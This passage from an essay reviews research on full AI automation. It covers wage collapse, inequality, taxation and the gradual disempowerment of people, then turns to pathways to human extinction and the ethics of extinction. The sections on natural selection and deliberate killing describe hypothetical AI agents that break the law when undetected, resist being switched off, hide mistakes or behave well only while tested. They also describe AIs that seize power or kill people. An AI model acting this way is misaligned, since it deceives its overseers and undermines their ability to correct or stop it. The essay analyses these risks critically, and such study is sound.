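| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover in about year 9 |

The values that Korinek and Suh chose imply that wages "collapse" by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units at the start to 0.5. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages then stay at 0.5 while the economy grows by 18% a year.

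*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as live performance. Only bottleneck work has to increase for the economy to keep growing.

In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Ricardo's argument is limited here because if people alone did some essential task, the whole economy could grow only as fast as their work did, so it would soon be worth using computing for that task as well. People alone may continue to do some supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to justify the computing. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated, but the paper calls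 this only an "intriguing possibility".

Restrepo finds that people's wages end up no higher than the value of the computing needed to replace them in the task where their work saves the most computing. Under this wage ceiling, output keeps growing with the supply of computing but wages do not, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. All living people together would then perform at most about 10^28 operations a second, while computers might eventually perform 10^54.

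Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of people moved to a zone without AI and worked there the way they do today, they would produce as much as they do now. In an efficient economy, nobody could raise total output by moving them there, so they must be producing at least as much outside the zone. The proof is about workers as a group, and some could still lose a great deal. Restrepo also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources.

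That assumption explains why Korinek and Suh find that wages fall. Restrepo's economy has no computing at all before AGI, so people in the AI-free zone would need nothing from outside. Korinek and Suh's workers already depend on capital. Full automation makes capital much more expensive to rent, because its owners can now use it without workers. In their numerical example the rent roughly triples, and a zone that had to pay it could not offer wages above 0.5 either. Real farmers and builders also need equipment and land, so Restrepo's result offers them little reassurance.

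In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) worries mainly about land, because people can build more machines and run more AIs but cannot make more land. Suppose landowners receive 10% of all income, and the number of workers (human and AI) and the amount of capital both grow a thousandfold. Wages then halve in the standard model Barnett uses, because 1,000^(−0.1) is about 0.5. Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it might for many years. But he argues that technology will eventually approach physical limits, while the number of AIs can keep growing.

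When humans were the only workers, wages had a floor in the long run, because people who earned too little to eat died and labour became scarcer. AI removes that floor because AIs can replace the people who die. Wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett estimates about a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. These are guesses informed by the argument. They are only about wages, and he does not predict that people will starve.

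How soon land could become a serious constraint depends on how fast an automated economy would grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this from the US government's record of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Building many more factories makes little sense today because there would be nobody to staff them, and people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If factories could also make their own workers, their owners could reinvest almost everything. Binder calculates that physical output could then double about once a year using 2017 methods, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of it, output would double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion* similarly estimates that robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.

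These are estimates of what would be possible once an automated economy existed. Binder expects output to take several years to double from today's level, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Factories might even employ more people during the boom. Minerals would not run short for a long time, since mining is only about 1% of output. But ten annual doublings would multiply output about a thousandfold, so Barnett's long run could arrive within decades. Binder's method can't show how changes in technology would affect wages in the meantime, because it holds technology fixed.

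### If some work stays human

These forecasts all depend heavily on whether machines can do every task or only nearly every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, if automation continues at a moderate pace but never reaches every task, labour's share of income can rise towards 100% instead of falling towards zero. The few tasks that only people can do become the scarce input to producing everything else, so their price rises.

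People might create this situation on purpose. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans, such as priest, judge or lawmaker, "nostalgic jobs". In their model, labour stays scarce as long as the human share of tasks is larger than L/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. The share that people need to keep falls as capital grows, from about 9% of tasks when capital is ten times as plentiful as labour to about 1% when it is a hundred times as plentiful.

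But this works only if customers keep insisting on a human as the price rises, and in the past they often haven't. Most people now wear factory-made clothes and listen to recordings, although they could hire a tailor or a musician. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because the AI providing it lacked "the human touch". Judges and lawmakers are safer, since the law decides whether a human must do their work, but there are few of them.

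The outlook for workers is worse if some resource is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, to the business-as-usual scenario and its owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years. Labour is no longer scarce after about 25 years, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. Automated research has the opposite effect, because better technology also makes workers more productive and can restart wage growth after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not model the two together, so they cannot say which effect would be stronger.

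### Jobs in 2026

AI is already changing how people work. About a quarter of American businesses used AI in late 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's survey. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. This shows that tasks are moving to AI, but not that anyone has lost a job, since those colleagues and contractors may be doing other work.

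Call centres are a good place to look for job losses because AI can hold a conversation and look up an account. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that employment in call centres worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after growing for more than a decade. In the Philippines, however, the industry association says that contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both can happen when AI makes staff more productive. Zhu cites a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 14%. A firm whose staff handle more calls may employ fewer of them, or it may cut prices and win more business.

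Broader studies also report different results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The findings are compatible, because employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting anybody's pay. However, interest rates rose sharply in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the American decline is due to AI.

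None of this can confirm or refute a claim about full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time even in scenarios where they later collapse, so healthy wages today don't show whether a collapse is coming. A 5% fall in one industry's employment is also weak evidence of a wage collapse, since farming lost a far larger share of its workers while wages in general rose.

If the wage ceiling is right, pay for tasks that AI can do completely should fall along with the cost of AI. If AI also took over new kinds of work soon after they appeared, that would weaken the usual reason for optimism, which is that people move into such work. A sustained fall in labour's share of income would be a further sign that AI is replacing workers, though it can have other causes, such as large companies gaining market power.

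### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method that Binder uses, expected machines to replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, even though horses had not become any worse at pulling things and must have had a comparative advantage in something. *What about the horses* acknowledges that many people raise this objection when an economist says that comparative advantage will protect human workers.

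The comparison fits the wage ceiling well. A horse's equivalent of a wage was its feed and care. Once a tractor could do the same work for less than it cost to keep a horse, farmers stopped replacing their horses, even though horses could still do useful work. Horses also needed land, and early in the twentieth century American farmers used roughly a quarter of their cropland to feed them. Tractors freed that land for more profitable uses. Barnett fears the same process could happen to people.

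The early history is also a warning that a machine can raise demand for the labor it later replaces. A comment on *What about the horses* points out that steam engines at first increased demand for horses, because railways needed them to haul goods to and from stations. That demand grew for decades, and an observer in 1880 could have concluded from the data that engines and horses were complements. Engines then became small enough to put in a cart, and they replaced the horses.

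A common reply is that people are much more adaptable than horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people and AI are far from perfect substitutes, so people can specialise, trade with AI and keep finding new ways to work alongside it. This is a good reply to the claim that today's AI will replace office workers as tractors replaced horses. It does not help if step 1 is true, because AI would then be at least as adaptable as people. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes a simple model in which people stay employed at a living wage if the technology that makes them more productive keeps up with the technology that replaces them. In this model, if the first improves by 1–2% a year and the second by 10% or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

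The comparison of workers with horses is a reasonable guide to what could happen to wages but a poor guide to what would happen to the people who earned them. Horses owned nothing, could not vote, and had no other income if their work did not cover their upkeep. Their owners decided how many of them there would be. People do have other income, and nobody breeds them for work.

### Living without wages

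In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from sources such as investments. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Many retired couples already live without wages, on a pension and savings. In an economy that doubled every year or two, even modest savings could provide a comfortable income.

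Many people have almost no savings. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of the world's adults owned about 2% of its wealth. Most of them live on what they earn, and people with no savings would get no income from capital, however high the returns. Trammell and Ho (2026) add in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that inequality could grow greatly even if many well-paid jobs survived, because a larger share of income would go to the owners of capital.

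*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, explains why this inequality might keep growing. Until now, capital and labour have mostly complemented each other. When the rich built more factories, they needed more workers to run them, so wages rose and the return on the next factory fell. Robots that can run the factories would end this. Capital would stay profitable however much of it there was, and those who saved the most and invested best would own an ever larger share of everything. *Dos Capital*, a reply, lists unstated assumptions in this forecast: that people will still own most of the capital and be able to manage it sensibly in competition with minds much better than theirs, and that everyone will go on respecting property claims, even claims to whole galaxies. The hope that people could live on their investments depends on the same assumptions.

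Governments could make up for missing savings with taxes. Suppose wages are 60% of output today, and full automation multiplies output by ten but eliminates wages. The government could then replace every lost wage with 6% of the new output. Protecting wages by holding back automation would cost far more. Korinek and Suh find that a government could keep wages growing by holding back automation, but that the country would eventually forgo nearly all the output it could have had.

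Restrepo suggests sharing the gains by either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine taxes on robots, computing and the text that AI models process, as well as public investment funds and "windfall clauses", promises by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits. They compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting, because whatever a government takes this year can't be used to build more capacity, and a high tax now leaves less to tax later. The best rate depends on how much people value the future relative to the present. People who need the money to eat can't wait long, which is a reason to start saving on their behalf before their wages fall.

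A 6% tax raises money only where there is something to tax. If a few countries own most of the AI, a call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to a California company that pays no tax in the Philippines, and she can't vote in American elections. Her government could tax the use of AI there, but not the company's profits. After full automation, she and anyone else without savings would depend on other people's willingness to share for their income. Citizens of the countries that own the AI could at least vote, though their votes would matter only if they kept their political power.

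## How people who are no longer needed could lose control and die out

People who can't earn a living could still live well if they had the power to insist on a share of what AI produces. There are two main arguments that they would lose this power. One treats AI systems as a population that evolves under competition. The other starts from the reasons why governments, markets and cultures have served people until now. Neither argument depends on AI being hostile. They aren't enough to predict extinction, though, because people can survive without power.

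### Natural selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), by the director of the Center for AI Safety, begins with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals have to vary, later ones have to resemble earlier ones, and some variants have to spread faster than others. Things without genes can meet these conditions, as web browsers did. Browsers differed, each version built on the last, and users left Internet Explorer for Chrome until Microsoft based its new browser on Chrome's technology.

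AI agents probably meet the conditions for natural selection too. They will vary, because a bank and an army will give their agents different goals and limits. They will inherit traits, because developers reuse the code, data and training methods of earlier models and imitate their rivals. The cheapest and most capable agents will spread, because customers buy more of them.

Hendrycks describes how competition would transfer decisions to these agents. A company at first checks everything its AI does, but after a year without a serious mistake it stops, because checking costs money. It gives the AI broader tasks, such as running a marketing campaign instead of writing one advertisement, and the AI then needs a budget and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose customers to those that do. Armies may face a harsher choice. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that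 giving AI more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of it, but that refusing means certain defeat. They might reasonably accept the risk, although both sides would be safer if neither did.

The last step is about which agents spread. Suppose one agent is told never to break the law and another is told only to avoid getting caught. They behave alike nearly all the time, but breaking the law is occasionally profitable, so the second agent earns its owner a little more and other companies copy it. An agent that users find awkward to switch off also lasts longer than one they can easily do without. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they spread the agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the less obvious example of an AI that helps people build more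 intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals trade favours when each can expect something in return, and AIs far more capable than people would gain little from trading favours with them. Animals also help their relatives, and a gene for doing so can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the helper's loss. AIs would have much more in common with one another than with people, so this mechanism would lead them to favour other AIs. Intelligence would not guarantee decency either. Anyone who relies on it to make AIs decent must believe that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for human beings, and that AIs would act on them.

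### Whether buyers and regulators select as nature does

People choose which AI systems to build, so AI might turn out more like dogs, which people bred, than like wolves. Hendrycks replies that the people choosing are competing with each other. A company picks the agent that keeps it in business, even if it would prefer a different one, and on this view nearly all commercial AI development is already a form of natural selection. But this shows only that companies are under pressure, not that the pressure produces agents that are bad for people.

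The Price equation, which describes how traits change in any population, helps to separate what buyers do from what developers do:

change in the average trait = [Cov(n, z) + E(n × d)] / N

Here z is how strongly an agent has the trait, n is the number of copies it leaves, and N is the average number of copies. The covariance Cov(n, z) is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. In the second term, d is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, and E(n × d) is the average of n × d over all agents. This term is usually small in nature, because mutations have no particular direction, but it can be large in AI because developers change their models on purpose.

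Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of agents hide their mistakes, and that companies make 10% more copies of them than of other agents because their work looks better. If nobody intervenes, these agents will make up half the population after about 48 rounds of copying. But if developers find and retrain more than one in eleven of them each round, the trait dies out. Hendrycks allows for this in his appendix, where he states Lewontin's conditions more exactly and adds that copying must pass on variation "without developmental bias". Retraining is such a bias, so whether selfish traits spread depends not only on the three conditions but also on how many of the selfish agents developers can find.

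The most worrying traits may be the hardest to find. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions only during official tests. The company sold about 11 million such cars before American regulators exposed it in 2015. An AI that could tell when developers were testing it might likewise behave well only during tests. Developers would then retrain the AIs they caught cheating and keep those that cheated too skilfully to be noticed.

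Regulators can also change which traits give an advantage. Hendrycks himself notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years, even though airlines compete fiercely. But an unsafe aircraft cannot get a licence, and crashes make the news, whereas a company may never learn that its AI misled it. It can also rent a less restricted AI from abroad if the rules at home are strict.

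Hendrycks's definition of selfishness causes a different problem, because it counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, which would make tractors selfish too. It is easy to show that AI will spread at the expense of workers, but much harder to show that it will deceive people or seize power. Hendrycks accepts that the danger is a matter of degree. He expects strong evolutionary pressure if AIs change quickly, differ widely and have owners who compete intensely. It is doubtful that AIs will differ widely, since a handful of companies train most of the leading models. If those companies do their work well, most agents will benefit, but a flaw they all miss could affect most agents at once.

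As long as people are the customers, an AI spreads by serving them or seeming to. That could change if companies run by AI traded mostly with one another.

### Why governments, markets and cultures have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people keep large social systems in line with their wishes in two ways. They do it openly by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They also do it without trying, because these systems need human work and thought, so a country that starves or terrorises its people too badly eventually fails. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this influence, even if every AI system does what its operator asks and none plots against anyone.

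The economy is the simplest case. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Companies grow and ship coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay because other companies need their work. If AI did the work, strikes would lose their force. People without other income could no longer buy things, and companies would produce for whoever still had money.

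At this point, though, the money would belong to the owners of AI, who are also people. An economy that served only them would be very unequal, but it would still follow human wishes. Kulveit and colleagues must therefore also argue that the owners would lose control. They suggest that AIs may make decisions too quickly, and on too large a scale, for anyone to check, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. This is possible, but they argue for it much more briefly than for the loss of wages.

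Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police may refuse to fire on their neighbours. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with AI surveillance and autonomous forces would have less to fear from its citizens. The closest example today is the rentier state, which gets its money from oil or another resource instead of from taxing its people, and so has less reason to listen to them.

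Oil states only partly support this argument. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens a comfortable living but little say in government, which suggests that people could lose power without becoming poor. All of these states still need human soldiers and police, so they are not evidence of what happens when a government needs nobody.

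A government's need for people's work has never been enough to protect them. Slave-owning societies depended on the people they enslaved but gave them no rights. Workers gained from being needed mainly when they could refuse to work. Pensioners do little paid work, but most rich democracies still protect them well because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. So people can keep political influence after their work is no longer needed, at least when they are a minority that everyone else expects to join.

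Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, by which they mean beliefs, customs, art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could be, because an ideology that destroyed its followers could not keep spreading. If AIs write, recommend and absorb much of what there is to read and watch, ideas could spread because they suit AIs. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is weak evidence, because Sydney first spread through people who found it fascinating.

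Human disempowerment could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but have less and less influence over what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in a wealthy economy.

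### How the losses could reinforce one another

A healthy system might correct a failing one. Voters could, for instance, make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public opinion. A correction can also create a new weakness. If the government supports everyone, people rely on a government that no longer needs them. And because the incentive to replace people with AI is present in all three systems at once, there may be no healthy system left to correct the others.

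A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of these effects. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose costs them k points of political influence, and that each point of political influence they lose costs them m points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of d points then grows to

d / (1 − km)

as long as km is less than one. If k and m are both 0.5, a loss of 10 points grows to about 13. If they are both 0.9, it grows to about 53. If km is one or more, the loss continues until people have no influence left.

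Losses can therefore reinforce one another without running out of control. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that k and m are greater than zero, but they do not estimate how large the effects are. They propose ways to find out, such as tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws are becoming. They also predict that the loss would be permanent, but they do not show this.

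### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulative risk, describe a society that slides towards disaster while people mostly look on. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

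Resistance could also begin before AI is very capable. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a point when the mere expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how people develop and use it. He doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls its economy, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results.

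Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will succeed. The Luddites lost. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made breaking machines punishable by death, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Workers later won shorter hours, legal unions and the vote, but an important reason was that factories could not run without them. Striking gave the screenwriters leverage because the studios still needed scripts.

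People have the most power to resist while employers and armies need them, but they may not yet have much to complain about. In some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages rise until shortly before they collapse. If people waited for the collapse to resist, strikes would have lost most of their force, and the government might have AI surveillance that could detect a protest before it started. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, but they do address it with this argument, which he does not refute.

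Kulveit and colleagues also reply to the point about different countries. They argue that a country that limited AI to protect its people might fall behind, so the most powerful countries would be the ones where people had the least influence. This assumes that holding back would lead to severe losses. Countries have gone without nuclear power or genetically modified crops for decades with only modest losses. But AI would be much harder to give up if it made rival economies double in size every year or two.

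Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that an AI might try to take over whatever the public did. If his criticism is right, a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely and violent conflict is more likely. That isn't entirely reassuring, since a war fought with AI could itself kill a great many people.

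### What could turn powerlessness into death

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could be involved in killing all or nearly all people. It groups them by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and gives a story for each group.

| Who intends to kill | The story in outline |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over farmland and pollute the environment, and people starve |
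| States | Automated forces escalate a war that leaders can't stop |
| Companies or other institutions | Companies with their own robot workforces fight governments |
| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity gone have AI's help |
| AI systems | AIs take power, keep people content for a time, then build an economy that can do without them |

The list covers every case of killing, because either somebody intends it or nobody does. It shows that the outcome is conceivable in several ways, but not that any of them is likely. Only the first and last stories depend on people no longer being needed, since the middle three could also happen while people still did most of the work. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which they consider less urgent because it is less abrupt.

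#### Competition for land and energy

In the first story, robots gain legal rights, earn money and vote, and people become a small minority of both customers and voters. In one region after another, land becomes more profitable for solar panels than for farming. Food runs short, and the robots have no reason to care about pollution that harms only living things. Most of the remaining people die within a few years after the world gives up farming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler path, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

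People have starved in this way before. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen showed that Bengal had about as much food in 1943 as in other recent years, but prices rose beyond what many rural workers could pay. Between two and three million people died. Sen later observed that no functioning democracy has had a major famine, because governments that face elections and a free press act in time. His work supports the link between lost income and death, but only where people have also lost their political power.

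The machine economy would have to grow enormously to crowd people out. The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and a typical solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre. If electricity use doubled nine times, solar farms would have to cover all the land on Earth. At the pace Binder thinks an automated economy could reach, nine doublings might take little more than a decade. Nuclear power would need far less land, but at that scale its waste heat would warm the planet at least as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. So a fast-growing machine economy could make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it.

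It could also easily keep people alive. The food energy that everyone needs is less than a thousandth of that electricity, and even very wasteful indoor farming could probably feed the world with a few per cent of it. If people starved, it would be because nobody with power was willing to spare that much. People also own the land today, and a farmer who sold to a solar company would have money for food. The first people at risk would therefore be those with no land or savings, and later anyone whose property rights the powerful stopped respecting.

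Hendrycks compares our position to that of gorillas, which people endanger without wishing them harm, because the two species need the same land. But the number of mountain gorillas has grown from about 250 in the 1980s to more than 1,000, because enough people cared about them to pay for guards and parks. This suggests that a powerless species can survive, but only if those with power want it to.

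#### Deliberate killing

An AI might kill people as a means to another goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can be dangerous without hating anyone, because more resources, continued operation and freedom to act are useful for many different goals, and people who might switch it off would be an obstacle. They add that this does not mean every capable AI would seek power or resist being stopped.

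*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) summarises a study by the think tank RAND of whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. It concludes that this would be very difficult, even if the AI were trying to kill everyone, because people are so numerous, widespread and adaptable. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. According to the news site The Sociable, however, the researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and said "we cannot rule out the possibility". They also pointed out that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

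Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the burden of proof. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the disaster and why no group anywhere would survive and adapt, so showing that civilisation would collapse is not enough.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND's study, objects that killing everyone would be much easier for an AI that already had control. It could take as long as it liked, and survivors could not rebuild or fight back. The objection is good, but it moves the difficulty to the earlier step of gaining control. RAND's findings apply best to an AI that attacks from a weak position and still needs people to run its power stations. An AI with robots to do all that work would no longer have this reason to keep people alive. Butler thought the same dependence would protect people until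 machines could reproduce by themselves.

Gradual disempowerment could therefore make deliberate killing easier, even if nothing in the process was deliberate at first. In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, the AIs treat people well while they are still needed. The survivors don't notice when the good treatment ends because they no longer have the means to find out.

#### Dwindling by choice

People might also have too few children to replace themselves. Hendrycks worries that AI companions that never argue or get bored could make human partners seem like hard work. If AI also raised the price of land and housing, having a family would be more expensive. The population could shrink this way without anyone being killed, and each person might be happy with their choice.

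Dying out through low birth rates would take centuries, and people could choose to have more children at any point. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay the same size. At 1.4, roughly the rate in the European Union, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and eight billion people would take about 1,700 years to die out. At South Korea's 2024 rate of about 0.75, it would take more than 600 years.

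Some groups would also probably never join a voluntary decline in births. The Amish, who limit their use of modern technology, have large families and double in number about every 20 years. If everyone else had few children, such groups would eventually make up most of the population, so in this case natural selection would help humanity survive. Complete extinction would require every group to dwindle, or someone to stop the exceptions from growing, which would make it involuntary. Even without extinction, the remaining people could be too few to defend themselves or to matter politically.

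### Which links have arguments behind them

Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as a sequence of steps in which people hand important decisions to AI, their own influence shrinks, they lose every realistic means of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence that the next will follow.

The first link has the strongest support because it needs only ordinary motives, such as saving money or winning a war, and does not depend on whether selfish AIs spread. There is also a good case for the second link, although Norway and the political strength of pensioners suggest that people can keep their influence after others stop needing them. The third and fourth links are mostly assumptions. Nobody has measured how strongly economic and political losses reinforce each other, and nobody knows whether people would resist while they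 still had the power to succeed.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how disempowerment would lead to extinction. They point out that human flourishing takes a lot of resources and that people without influence might not be able to secure them. That is a reason to expect hardship, and perhaps many deaths. Everyone would die only if the AIs or people in charge were also hostile or completely indifferent, and if no group could survive out of their reach. An AI system that cared even slightly about people could keep them alive using very little of its resources, so whether people survive depends more on the values of whoever ends up in control than on the competition that put them there.

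## Why the end of humanity would be bad

Step 4 of the argument is that the disappearance of humanity would be a grave loss. Almost everyone would agree if it happened because an AI killed eight billion people. But people have different reasons for agreeing, and some of those reasons don't apply if nobody dies early or if AIs carry on after us.

In *Human Extinction* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for instance because people suffer or die early. On "further-loss views", the absence of people is also bad, however it came about. Torres mostly favours an equivalence view but still thinks it very important to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because of the suffering and death it would cause.

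### What existing people would lose

An average person alive today can expect to live about another 40 years, so killing everybody would take away more than 300 billion years of life. The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death cannot harm the person who dies, since by then nobody is left to harm. The usual reply is that death is bad because it deprives people of the years, friendships and work they would otherwise have had. On that account, even an instant, painless extinction would be terrible. It would be worse if people saw it coming, because they would also lose the comfort of knowing that their children and friends will live on.

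According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person can reject a principle only because of what it would do to some individual. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this test to four possible objections to causing extinction. Existing people would die or suffer physically, and they might suffer psychologically, so they could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. The other two objections fail because people who never come into existence can't reject anything, and the loss of civilisation and rational life does not in itself harm any individual. She concludes that causing extinction would not be wrong if it did nothing to existing people against their will. It might still be bad, though, because Scanlon's theory covers only what people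 owe one another. For example, someone who blew up a beautiful, uninhabited canyon might destroy something valuable without wronging anyone.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) questions the assumption that possible people have no claims. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it isn't better for them than never existing. If so, possible people might have some claim to exist, though not necessarily one as strong as existing people's claim to be helped. Such a claim would be a reason to avoid an empty future, but a weaker reason to avoid one full of happy AIs, since possible AIs might have the same kind of claim.

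A person-affecting view leads to similar conclusions. It holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, extinction is exactly as bad as its effects on existing people. If machines killed everyone and then built billions of happy successors, the successors' happiness would not make up for a single death, because the successors would have lost nothing by never being built. The view therefore provides a very strong objection to violent replacement, but none to voluntary replacement that harms nobody. It also gives full weight to what people alive today could gain from AI, such as better medicine, which may justify taking some risk.

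In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit identified a serious problem for the strict person-affecting view. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few centuries they have changed who exists. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and 300 years later the waste poisons thousands of people. Those people would never have existed under a more careful policy, so if their lives are worth living, the careless policy has not made them worse off. The strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the careless policy was no worse than the careful one, which is hard to believe. Future people must matter in some way that the view leaves out. This does not mean that there should be as many of them as possible, because one can want whoever is alive in 300 years to live well without minding how many there are.

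### People who would never be born

Everyone alive today will die eventually, whether or not humanity survives. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even without extinction, many of these billions of deaths will be early and horrible. The main difference extinction would make seems to be that nobody would outlive the people who die.

To show how much this difference matters, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much worse than the step from peace to 99%, though he expected most readers to think the opposite. If only deaths mattered, the first step would be worse, since it would kill 7.92 billion of today's population and the second would kill another 80 million. But Parfit's reason was that civilisation is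 only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more. The survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and almost all of human history might still lie ahead.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how many future lives extinction could prevent. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 more lives, over a million for every person alive today. Even if humanity lasted only a million years in all, roughly the typical lifespan of a mammal species, and the population stayed at eight billion, about 70 trillion people would still be to come.

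Parfit's conclusion also depends on whether the survivors would recover. Suppose, for simplicity, that a death and a good life never lived are equally large losses. Let N be the number of people alive now, F the number of future lives at stake, and r the chance that the surviving 1% rebuild. The first step then costs 0.99N + (1 − r)F, and the second costs 0.01N + rF. The second is larger only if

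(2r − 1)F > 0.98N

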